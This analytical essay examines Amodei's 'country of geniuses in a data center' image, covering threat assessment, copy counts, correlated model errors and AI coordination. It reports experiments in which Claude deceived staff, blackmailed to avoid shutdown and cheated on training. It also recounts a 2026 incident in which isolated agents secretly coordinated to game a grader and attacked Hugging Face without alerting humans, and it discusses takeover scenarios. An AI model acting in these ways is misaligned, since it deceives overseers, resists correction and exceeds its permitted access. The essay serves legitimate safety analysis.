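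The thought experiment deliberately leaves intentions open. Amodei then writes that people have also worried about world domination by human countries, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But Nazi Germany's aggression soon became clear. Walt uses Germany to make the opposite point, that resources alone don't explain who fights whom. Germany's side was weaker in both world wars, but other countries feared it because of how it behaved. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia had 27.9 percent of the world's industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria. In the Second, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defence by about 4.5 to 1.

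On Walt's theory, a very powerful newcomer is a threat, but how grave a threat depends on what it wants. The United States could conquer Canada, yet for most of the past century few Canadians worried about this. They had a long record of good behaviour to go on, however, and a country that appeared yesterday has no record at all. Walt also notes in a footnote that the sluggish response to Nazi Germany ended only when events removed all doubt about Hitler's aims. An adviser who insists on that much certainty will usually get it too late, and the delay does more harm when the other side thinks ten times as fast. I think most historians would agree that the premise holds for newcomers with overwhelming power, though "grave threat until we know better" is a more careful conclusion than "the worst threat in a century".

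### Capability, intention and why nobody has to prove hostility

Judging a country's capability means working out what it could do with its weapons, money and skills, while judging its intentions means working out what it will try to do, based on its interests, its record and what its leaders say. Defence planners tend to trust judgements of capability more, because leaders can lie or quickly change their minds, while an army takes years to build.

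With AI the difference is smaller, because a lab can change a model's capabilities within months and can study its intentions in ways that no spy could study a government's. Researchers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times. They can also examine its internal workings, where Amodei says they have identified tens of millions of "features" that correspond to ideas people understand. And they can try to shape its intentions. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a document describing the character and values it should have, while no adviser has ever been able to shape the values of a hostile power's whole population this way.

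The results so far are mixed. When researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, Claude deceived and undermined the company's employees. In another experiment, they told Claude that they were about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. Other companies' models often did the same. In a third experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks despite instructions not to, apparently concluded that it was a "bad person", and began misbehaving in other ways. The researchers fixed this by telling Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the training environment.

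Critics call experiments like these entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar unintended traps, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments. Another problem with testing is that a model may detect that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and when researchers removed another model's internal belief that it was being evaluated, it behaved worse.

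All this is evidence that labs can't yet guarantee what goals their models will have. It doesn't show that a future model will aim to take over, and Amodei rejects the claim that this is inevitable. The usual argument is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek it. Amodei thinks this mistakes "a vague conceptual argument" for proof, since real models pick up a mix of humanlike personalities from their training and don't pursue one goal with perfect consistency. TheZvi calls this a straw man. He says power is useful to a system whether it has one goal or a hundred, and he expects the psychological quirks to fade as models become more capable.

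The adviser can ignore this dispute, which is the main strength of Amodei's image. Somebody who thinks AI will probably be friendly can still agree that 50 million strangers with this much power need watching. The usual reassurance, that AI will only do what people tell it to, doesn't help much either. The adviser has to fear the geniuses if they are disloyal, and whoever gives them orders if they are perfectly loyal. TheZvi argues that if something can take over the world and you can control it, you can take over too.

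A middle option is an AI that refuses to do terrible things no matter who asks, including its owner. Claude's constitution includes a few such absolute prohibitions, including one against helping to make biological weapons. But the adviser would need good evidence that the AI would keep refusing under pressure, which again raises the problem of judging a model's intentions from tests it may recognise.

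Reasoning from capability can also lead people to assume the worst about intentions without checking. *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (Walt 1991) describes how early Cold War strategists assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to expand, and put more effort into deterring expansion than into testing that assumption or asking where the desire came from. They paid little attention to diplomacy. An adviser who begins by saying "we don't know what this country wants" could easily make the same mistake, preparing for the worst case for so long that they come to treat it as established.

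### Five worries and one verdict

Only the worry about the country's own intentions treats it as a country. When terrorists hire the geniuses they are mercenaries, and when a dictator owns them they are closer to a weapon. In the economic worry they are foreign competitors, and in the last one they are hardly there at all, since the danger comes from what their inventions do to everyone else. (Whether millions of copies would act as one even in the first case is a separate problem.)

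This matters most for terrorism. Amodei argues that skill and murderous intent seldom occur in the same person. Someone who could make and release a plague is likely to have a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. The cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with sarin gas in Tokyo in 1995, had a member trained in virology who tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, and even he failed. An AI that walks an angry loner through each step would supply the missing skill. One copy is enough for this, so the risk doesn't depend on there being 50 million geniuses, or on whether they have a government or a foreign policy.

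Amodei notes part of this in a footnote. He explains that seizing power depends on whether one actor can become stronger than everyone else, so the most powerful actors are the main concern. Destruction can be much easier than defence, so there the main concern is the large number of weak actors. The image of a country naturally conveys concentrated power, but it poorly represents something that millions of separate customers can rent.

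The five worries don't simply add up, even though an official can put several dangers from one source into a single report, as officials routinely do. Amodei begins the chapter on terrorism by supposing that the AI is under control, and the chapter on the economy by setting aside all the security risks. The worries are a series of "even if" arguments, and some of them can't come true together, at least not for the same geniuses. If there is a one in ten chance that the AI is disloyal, the dangers of a loyal AI apply only in the other nine cases in ten.

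Something can still be a grave threat however the uncertainty turns out, and this is arguably a better reason for alarm than any one of the stories. But it helps the adviser much less in deciding what to do. Testing a model's loyalty won't stop a terrorist from using a loyal one. Stricter checks on companies that make DNA to order might stop the terrorist. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. But those checks won't stop a dictator with a drone army.

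The problem with the economic and indirect worries is that they aren't security threats in the usual sense. Amodei makes a similar distinction, describing his first three chapters as "essentially about security risks" before moving on to jobs. He expects AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and create personal fortunes in the trillions. The indirect effects he lists include much longer lifespans, new religions invented by AI, and people no longer seeing a purpose in life. These changes could be enormous, but it's hard to see what a national security adviser would do about most of them.

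Walt would probably have kept them out of the report. He defines security studies as the study of "the threat, use, and control of military force" and resists adding poverty, disease or recessions. He says these problems deserve attention, but counting everything harmful as a security threat would make the field incoherent and solutions harder to find. He concedes to scholars who wanted the wider definition that military power doesn't guarantee well-being.

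With AI, though, economic worries may also be security worries. TheZvi thinks that a country like this would effectively take over just by taking part in the economy, because it would control a growing share of the world's resources without attacking anyone. Amodei makes the related point that democratic governments ultimately need their citizens to keep the economy running, and that citizens lose this leverage if AI does the work. If either is right, part of the economic worry belongs with the worries about power. If neither is, the adviser can drop the last two worries, and the verdict will rest on the other three, which were already its main basis.

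### A country that builds its successor

TheZvi mainly complains that the thought experiment "buries the lede". He agrees with Amodei that the geniuses could take over, but he thinks they would very obviously use their talents to build better AI. They would solve robotics, get more out of each chip, and go into full recursive self-improvement. So he thinks asking what 50 million geniuses might do over several years is mostly the wrong question, because by then they would have become something else and the point of no return would have passed.

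He credits Greenblatt with a similar criticism, that Amodei considers only modest gains in capability, up to the level of the geniuses, and then writes as if progress mostly stops. Greenblatt thinks AIs doing AI research might make years or even decades of software progress in a single year. In the interview with Patel, he thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, it would probably beat all humans on the job within about a year.

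Amodei does discuss self-improvement. Earlier in the same essay, he writes that AI already speeds up Anthropic's work on the next models and may build its successors by itself within one or two years. Later he warns that whoever leads could use this loop to extend the lead until nobody can catch up. But he is worried there about which state will be first, and he doesn't consider what the adviser's 50 million people would be like a year later.

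This objection is to the premise that the AI population resembles a human country. Human countries change slowly. Children take twenty years to grow up and are about as clever as their parents, so other governments have time to watch a country, deter it and form alliances against it. If TheZvi and Greenblatt are right, the AI population would be more dangerous than a country. The imagined report would then be too mild, and the habits an adviser learned from dealing with countries would be misleading. TheZvi thinks that relying on a balance of power is one of those habits. People keep each other in check partly because each person can be in only one place at a time and eventually dies, whereas an AI with more hardware can make more copies of itself.

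It would also weaken Amodei's evidence about intentions. His findings about blackmail and bad personalities, and the training that corrects them, all come from models that people can still supervise. Greenblatt doubts that people can learn much from these models about systems far beyond human ability, whose actions people might not understand even after a long investigation. He put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent, largely for this reason.

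Amodei's best reply is his 2024 argument that a smarter system would still have to wait for experiments. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which uses the same chips that the geniuses run on, so trying out a million ideas at once would leave fewer chips to run the geniuses. If chips are a tight constraint, the country will improve steadily and the adviser's picture of it will stay roughly accurate for a while, but if better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips, the picture will be out of date almost at once. Nobody has tested this at anything near the level of a country of geniuses. In any case, the year or so in Greenblatt's forecast is a short time for a government to decide what to do.

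### What counts as a response in proportion?

Greenblatt agreed with the imagined report, and would have said "ever" rather than "in a century". But he and TheZvi found it hard to accept how little Amodei asked for afterwards. An official who had just described the worst threat in a century would hardly then recommend transparency rules for AI companies and more study. Greenblatt wished Amodei had distinguished what a reasonable government should do from what Amodei thought was possible when few politicians were interested.

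Amodei explained that rules impose costs on people who doubt the risk and may be right. He wanted "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before supporting anything much tougher, apart from chip controls, which he wanted immediately. That is a respectable view about regulation, but the adviser calls the country a grave threat because of what it could do, without waiting to learn what it wants. An adviser who required evidence of imminent danger from a foreign power would not act until its troops were moving. Amodei used the adviser's standard to judge how serious the problem was and a stricter one to decide how much to do about it. He came closer to the adviser's standard in September, when he asked for slower progress, but by then he could cite the attack on Hugging Face.

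## What "fifty million geniuses" assumes about number, speed and ability

Amodei gives his country 50 million geniuses and a tenfold time advantage, but he doesn't explain where the 50 million comes from. His definition of powerful AI includes millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. One million such copies would do the desk work of 10 million to 100 million people.

Fifty million falls inside that range, so it could be a measure of work that already includes speed, such as a million copies that each work fifty times as fast as a person. Applying the tenfold time advantage would then count speed twice. If fifty million is instead the actual number of copies, the time advantage is separate, and the country does the work of 500 million people, or of 5 billion if its copies run at the top speed in the definition.

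| What "50 million" means | Copies | Speed of each copy | Desk work, in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total work | 1 million | 50 times human | 50 million |
| Total work, with speed counted twice | 1 million | 50 times human, then 10 times more | 500 million |
| Number of copies, ten actions to one | 50 million | 10 times human | 500 million |
| Number of copies, top speed | 50 million | 100 times human | 5 billion |

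The speed is just as unclear. Amodei writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster" than humans and, in the same sentence, that the country takes ten actions for every one of ours. His original range of 10 to 100 times human speed came from how fast 2024 models read and wrote pages. He added in a footnote that larger models tend to run more slowly, that better chips speed them up, and that the two effects had roughly cancelled out so far.

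But many models now take longer to answer than their writing speed suggests, because they write out long chains of reasoning first. If a model writes thirty pages of working for each page of its answer, at twenty seconds a page, the finished page takes about ten minutes, which is not much faster than a person. On the other hand, a copy can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so a copy that only matched human speed would still do the work of about four people.

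A headcount also doesn't distinguish between more workers and faster ones. A proof that takes a mathematician ten years of consecutive steps would take a copy running at fifty times human speed about ten weeks. Fifty mathematicians at ordinary speed might finish no sooner than one, because each step depends on the one before it. For work like this, a million fast copies are more formidable than 50 million geniuses at ordinary speed, even though the two groups have the same total working capacity.

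The copies also need chips and electricity. Suppose that 30 chips can serve 100 copies at once and each chip draws a kilowatt. Fifty million copies would then need 15 million chips and 15 gigawatts, roughly the output of fifteen large nuclear reactors. If only ten copies can share the 30 chips, the fifty million would need 150 gigawatts, almost a third of average electricity use in the United States. Making each copy faster usually means letting fewer copies share the chips, so the country is unlikely to reach the top of the range for both number and speed. Hagens complained that the 2026 essay has almost nothing about energy, water or materials, and called this its great blind spot. He is nearly right. Amodei treats chips as the main bottleneck and mentions water only to dismiss it as a worry.

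### Fifty million copies of the same opinion

A country of 50 million people has many different opinions, which is useful when nobody knows the answer to a question. If a government asked everyone to estimate how many missiles a rival has and averaged the answers, many of the errors would cancel because some people would guess too high and others too low. Copies of one model learned from the same data in the same way, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging their answers would cancel less of the error.

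Statisticians have a formula for how much this costs. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation r, the average of N estimates has an error variance of σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. Independent estimates would give σ²/N. The N correlated estimates are therefore worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. If r is zero, every copy counts. If r is 0.01, which sounds negligible, 50 million copies are worth about 100 independent judges. The first 10,000 copies already provide 99 of them, and the other 49,990,000 add one more. However many copies there are, the number can never exceed 1/r.

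A correlation of 0.01 is low for today's models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 downloadable models 529 questions with numerical answers that people can only estimate. In 2.5 million responses, the errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.906 across the questions. Thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimators, and averaging their answers reduced the error of a single copy by a median of 1.7 percent. The reduction would have been 74 to 79 percent if the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question.

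On any single question, the copies' answers scattered independently around the model's typical answer. That typical answer was wrong, and averaging more copies only gets closer to it. When the researchers let the copies see each other's answers and revise their own, the spread of opinion within a team fell by 93 percent, but the shared error hardly changed. An official who consulted such a team would hear near-unanimous advice that was about as wrong as before.

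Asking several different models helps somewhat. Their errors correlated at 0.591, so thirty answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. No mixture of models beat the most accurate single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same problem with multiple-choice questions. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

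Most of the models in the estimation experiment are small, and none is close to powerful AI. Geniuses would make fewer errors, and a hundred independent Nobel-level judges would still be better than any government's present advisers. Copies that had spent weeks on different work would also have different information, and a lab could train groups of them differently, as Amodei suggests. But greater ability won't necessarily make models' errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

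The formula applies only to pooled judgement. If 50 million copies each translate a different document, the country gets 50 million translations, although they may all contain the same mistranslated word. Having more copies also helps when they are searching for something. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, gave competition mathematics problems to 13 small models that mostly had to answer before explaining. A single copy was right 29.7 percent of the time, but at least one copy in a team of thirty was right 47.1 percent of the time. Voting captured almost none of this gain, because the copy with the right answer was usually outnumbered.

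A search is useful only if someone or something can recognise the right answer. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, fifty million independent attempts will almost certainly produce a solution, and if a computer can check solutions automatically, the failed attempts waste only electricity. More copies won't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

Some of the adviser's fears, such as hacking, involve this kind of search. A hacker knows at once when an attempt has succeeded, so being able to make millions of attempts is an advantage. There is no comparable test for a plan to split an alliance or outmanoeuvre a rival over ten years. A government could ask for a million such plans, but the copies judging them would have the same blind spots as the copies that wrote them.

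### What waiting does to a time advantage

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job does little if the rest stays slow. The same arithmetic works for a country of fast thinkers. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a five-year project consists of four years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits, so p is 0.8. A hundredfold speed-up reduces the four years of thinking to about two weeks. The year of waiting remains, so the project finishes only 4.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 5 times faster.

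| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

This may be how Amodei gets from "hundreds of times faster" to ten actions for our one. If waiting takes just under a tenth of the time a job requires and thinking takes the rest, making the thinking 300 times faster makes the whole job ten times faster. However, he gives no calculation, and he writes of "cognitive" actions, which don't obviously involve any waiting.

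The formula assumes that a project's waiting time is fixed. But a country of geniuses can also use its intelligence to shorten the wait, as Amodei argued in 2024. He suggested that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments and so need fewer in the second. Once thinking is very fast, nearly all the remaining gain comes from waiting less. Halving the waiting time in the five-year project raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.3, whereas thinking infinitely fast would add only 0.2.

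An adviser should therefore expect the time advantage to differ from threat to threat. Writing propaganda and looking for flaws in software are almost all thinking, so an advantage of ten to one may even be too low an estimate. An army of drones also needs motors, batteries and factories. A country of geniuses could design a better drone in an afternoon but still have to wait a year for the factory. Governments would have the longest warning of the threats that need the most equipment.

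### How good the geniuses are so far

In mathematics, AI has come close to Amodei's standard. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with definite answers that a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, so it no longer distinguishes the best models. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems and reduced the set from 50 to 43, but these changes can't explain such a large rise.

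OpenAI then published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors, so nobody yet knows how many theorems the manuscripts prove. A Lean proof also can't show whether a theorem is interesting. Still, Amodei's definition required a system that can prove unsolved theorems, and on this one point he was probably about right to expect it as early as 2026.

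AI has done less well at research without an answer key. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors judged the resulting research and rejected both attempts. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did similarly on one of the papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. But we would expect this result if AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth finding out.

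Anthropic has published figures on how a large number of capable copies affects its own research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported about 30,000 agents working at a time, but found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research. It rated Claude as leading 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work.

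The bottleneck formula makes this less surprising. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. That is a simplification, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, and a share of the work isn't the same as a share of the time. If the share that still depends on people fell to a tenth, the same formula would allow a tenfold speed-up, so a modest effect today is weak evidence that the effect will still be modest in two years.

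Thomas Wolf, who predicted the "country of yes-men on servers", thinks high test scores are the wrong thing to look for. In *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), he used his own career to explain why. He was a straight-A student who could predict what the examiners would ask. When he began a PhD, he found he was a mediocre researcher, because he struggled to question what he had learned or to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks people wrongly imagine Einstein as an even better version of the good student.

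Wolf and Amodei both think that one or two breakthroughs a year account for most scientific progress, and both cite the long delay before anyone used CRISPR for gene editing. Amodei concludes that many more clever people would have found this use sooner, while Wolf concludes that finding it required someone to doubt the accepted view of what CRISPR was, and that a million obedient students might have kept describing bacterial immune systems.

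The results of 2026 don't settle this. Wolf had already predicted that AI would soon produce at least one proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, and he said it wouldn't count. He argued that even a brilliant move in the board game Go only answers a question set by the rules, while the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go. He proposed testing a model on a recent discovery it has never seen, to see whether it asks the right questions. His remark that language models hadn't generated any new knowledge looks dated, unless nearly all of OpenAI's manuscripts turn out to be wrong or trivial. His doubt about paradigm shifts could remain plausible for much longer, because they are rare and take years to recognise.

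However, Wolf was replying to the essay about scientific benefits, and his objection is much weaker against the essay about threats. Breaking into a power company's network, improving a drone and monitoring a population are already defined problems. A dictator would much rather have 50 million excellent students who do as they are told than 50 million people who ask whether everyone is wrong.

### From capability to power

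Even if the geniuses were as able as Amodei imagines, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would deny that ability alone made them powerful. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the two Princeton computer scientists define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that power, rather than intelligence, matters in judging AI's effects. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that "slippery" ideas of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded thinking about advanced AI. A model may be a better strategist than any living general, but it has no troops to command until someone provides them or it finds a way to take them.

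dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, explains the disagreement using a diagram from the essay. People who worry about superintelligence assume that a more capable model will be a more powerful one, so they concentrate on keeping it under control. Narayanan and Kapoor see a step in between, where companies, regulators and courts decide what an AI system may do. They think most safety work belongs there, and they expect a growing part of people's jobs to consist of supervising AI.

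Amodei answers the claim that software has no body by saying that the geniuses could use robots or hire people, and the same reply applies here. But the time advantage he describes doesn't account for the limits of either route. People they hire work at human speed. Better robots have to be built in a factory, and large payments and orders leave records that a bank or a supplier may question.

The more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people have strong reasons to give AI power voluntarily. An agent that can't open files, run code or spend money isn't much use to a business. dkalish expects the profit motive and the race between the United States and China to overcome many of the obstacles to wider use. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that AI may well have gradual effects at first and still not be an ordinary technology. The agents that attacked Hugging Face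 in 2026 used access that nobody had meant to give them, so capability has already become power without anyone's consent, at least on a small scale.

The distinction is most reassuring about a disloyal AI that starts with nothing, and is little reassurance about a government that already has an army and uses the geniuses to direct it.

### Which limits survived into the 2026 essay

Amodei didn't repeat his 2024 list of five limits in the 2026 essay, although he still says in his definition of powerful AI that the physical world may slow a copy down. The omission makes sense for one of the five, constraints from humans, because these bind only an AI that respects them. The other four would hold back a hostile country of geniuses as much as a friendly one.

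Amodei does mention the limits in places in the 2026 essay, usually as delays. He accepts that some businesses will take years to adopt AI, but says this will "merely buy us time". He takes the slowness of the world into account most fully when he discusses defence against a biological attack. A disease spreads by itself, while governments have to detect it and then organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. On the economy, he considers AIs that are "thousands of times more productive" than humans. By the bottleneck formula, even a thousandfold gain on a single project would be possible only if waiting had taken up less than a thousandth of the original time, or if the AIs also found ways to shorten the wait.

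He has also changed his mind about physical work. In 2024 he thought humans would probably keep an advantage in it, perhaps even an absolute one, "for a significant time", and that the human economy might still make sense for a little while after the country of geniuses arrived. In 2026 he wrote that AI would speed up the development of robots and then control them, and he worried that people couldn't rely on physical work for long. He didn't cite any new results in robotics to explain the change. If he was right in 2024, a new country of geniuses would depend on human workers for a good while, and those workers could refuse to cooperate.

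Chaos matters most for the "virtual Bismarck" who would plan a government's strategy. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Amodei suspected that the economy is a bit like a chaotic system, and that people have to manage it in a mostly decentralised way because nobody can predict it well enough from the centre. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had argued the opposite to him, that companies like Walmart now know more about consumers than any decentralised process could. War and diplomacy are surely no easier to predict than shopping, since opponents try to be unpredictable. A virtual Bismarck could still be far better than any human strategist, but it would often have to act and then wait for its opponents to respond at their own pace.

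## What "country" assumes about unity, ownership and foreignness

The adviser in Amodei's January 2026 essay worries about the "country" as an actor with its own aims, as mercenaries that anyone can rent, and as an instrument that a state or company owns. The difference matters because governments deal with attackers by threatening them, making agreements with them or punishing them, which they can't do until they know who the attacker is.

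### One cyberattack, three suspects

Suppose somebody shuts down the computers of hospitals and power companies in a dozen countries, and investigators trace the attack to thousands of copies of one AI model in a commercial datacenter.

If the copies attacked for reasons of their own, the adviser would have no obvious party to threaten. Deterrence works on a party that understands the threat, has something to lose and can change course. A state has cities and an army to lose, but the copies run on chips that belong to someone else. The adviser could threaten to switch them off, but they might not care, or they might rush to act first. Claude's occasional blackmail when it faced shutdown is a small hint that they might act first. Bombing the datacenter would punish the country it stands in, which may be one of the victims.

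Bargaining might work better. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes giving AIs legal rights so that they have a reason to avoid violent rebellion and theft. An AI that can pursue its aims lawfully has less need to break the law, and it also has something to lose, which deterrence requires too. But a government would need to know that the copies it dealt with could make commitments for the others, and that next year's model would keep them. Treaties between states usually remain in force after the politicians who signed them have gone, but nobody has worked out how a model could bind its successor. A court gains little by fining a program that owns nothing, so the company that built or ran it would probably have to pay.

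If a criminal gang rented the copies, the copies' own aims would hardly matter. The police would look for the gang, and the adviser would put pressure on any government that sheltered it. The company, like a bank, would have to check its customers, and it might be liable if it had ignored obvious signs. The hospitals could also rent the same geniuses to defend themselves, which nobody can normally do with an enemy country. Amodei has some hope that defenders can keep up with AI-led hacking if people invest enough, but he expects much less of defences against a plague.

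However, "mercenaries" isn't quite the right word for these copies. A mercenary gets paid, can turn down a job and can change sides for more money, whereas here the company gets the money.

If a government ordered the attack, the adviser would face a familiar problem. Governments have a lot to lose, they can sign treaties, and international law holds them responsible for what their agencies do. If a company's managers ordered it, prosecutors could charge the managers. The number and brilliance of the geniuses would affect how much damage they did, but not who was to blame.

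These cases overlap in practice. Amodei notes that AI has already led cyberattacks, including some for state-sponsored espionage, so a government may be a customer as well as an owner. After an attack, the government or customer that ordered it could claim that the AI had acted alone, and the company could blame a customer.

The hospitals would see the same damage in every case. To tell the cases apart, investigators would need the instructions the copies received, the name on the account that paid for them and the records of what they did. Most of this would be on the company's computers, so the adviser should probably call the company first. Someone who pictured an attack by an unknown foreign country would not think to do that.

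### Would the geniuses act as one?

Even the number of countries is uncertain. *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a Fortune article on Amodei's January essay, ran under a headline that gave every AI cluster the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners. On that reading, ten clusters would be ten countries. But if all ten ran the same model, it might be more accurate to call them one country with ten territories.

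Several countries of geniuses might keep each other in check, as human states sometimes do. Amodei doubts that people can rely on this balance. AI companies train their models with similar techniques, which may fail in the same way at the same time. Training also costs so much that all the systems in use might be built from a handful of base models, the large general models that companies adapt for particular purposes.

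If five AI systems each have a 10 percent chance of being disloyal, and those chances are independent, all five will be disloyal in one case in 100,000. If a single shared flaw determines whether they are disloyal, all five will be disloyal in one case in ten. Even if only half of each system's risk comes from a shared flaw, the figure is about one in twenty.

Variety does, however, raise the chance that at least one of the five systems is disloyal, from 10 percent if they share everything to 41 percent if they are independent. It therefore makes people safer only if loyal AIs can stop a disloyal one. Amodei fears that where attack is easier than defence, a few misaligned copies could do terrible damage no matter how many loyal copies there are. If so, five different systems would be more dangerous than five similar ones.

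Copies that share a flaw might still not work together. Fifty million copies of a miser would all hoard money, but they wouldn't share it with each other. Copies that each cared only about their own task could be equally disloyal to people and still fight over chips.

TheZvi makes a stronger claim that would fill this gap. He expects advanced AIs to be good enough at decision theory, the study of rational choice, to be "essentially perfectly coordinated", even if they weren't mostly instances of the same model. A standard puzzle shows how this could work. Suppose two copies of an AI can each spend one unit of effort to give the other three. A selfish reasoner refuses, because refusing saves a unit whatever the other does, and if both refuse, both get nothing. But a copy that knows the other will reason exactly as it does can rule out the outcomes in which only one of them helps. That leaves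 both helping, which makes each two units better off, or neither helping, so it helps without needing to trust the other.

The argument is strongest when the copies face the same choice and know that they do. A copy that has nearly finished its task has more to lose than one that has already failed, so the two could decide differently despite having the same model weights. Differences in hardware, which TheZvi himself expects to be very large, would also make the copies' situations less alike.

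The country might not stay united over time either. One reader replied to TheZvi that AIs smarter than people would see the danger of building something much smarter than themselves, and would delay full recursive self-improvement until they knew how to do it safely. The geniuses would then have the same problem with their successors that people have with the geniuses.

Amodei relies on a balance of power when he writes about dictators. He thinks only a "comparably smart and numerous" country of geniuses could counter one that a dictator owned. This assumes that each population of AIs obeys its owner. If the rivals trained their AIs in similar ways, a shared flaw could make both lose control of them in the same crisis, just when each had handed its defence to them.

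### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that Amodei cited in September is the best evidence so far of how a large group of copies behaves when nobody is directing it. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings. Its statements about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are based on the reasoning the agent wrote down as it worked.

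OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible. Some agents, usually ones with an impossible task, looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for each other. In less than a week, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

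The agents quickly developed something like an administration. One agent with a large budget of computing time took over the notes of another agent with the same task, decided to delegate, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that originated with it. The agents had rules about who owned a shared resource, and they could ask others to hold off or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

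Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results might help the rest. Recruiters looked for agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

But the agents were hardly a unified nation. Some ignored requests to hold off, and one complained that somebody reckless or malign had overwritten its work. Another proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. An agent that had promised to sacrifice its run tried to put it off for two hours, until another insisted it keep its word. The agent that had invented one of the risky experiments removed its version just before finishing, to protect its result. One agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences, and the agent that had suggested it complied.

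Most of the agents didn't join out of loyalty to the group, either. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were classified as interested in how the test would be scored, and only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. They wanted information that happened to be useful to nearly all of them.

The agents weren't independent individuals either. Of the 533 active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined in, many after noting that the attack was outside their task. None alerted a human. A few hundred people from different backgrounds would surely have included more who objected, and probably one who reported the attack.

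The agents also shared a mistake. Early on, they had found a way to produce answers that would have passed the test. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would examine their records and disqualify them. OpenAI was using no such grader, yet hundreds of agents worked together for days to fool it, and they attacked another company largely to learn more about the grader. Copies in the estimation experiments had the same weakness. When they consulted each other, they came to agree without becoming more accurate.

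Agents that were similar, faced similar trouble and could talk to each other carried out a large joint operation without a common government or a lasting common purpose. Sharing a model wasn't enough by itself, since most of the agents OpenAI launched never took part. The attack faded quickly. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs.

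With the perfect coordination TheZvi describes, these agents would not have had to plead with each other, check signatures or hold each other to promises. But he was writing about much more capable systems, and these agents noticeably improved their methods in four days.

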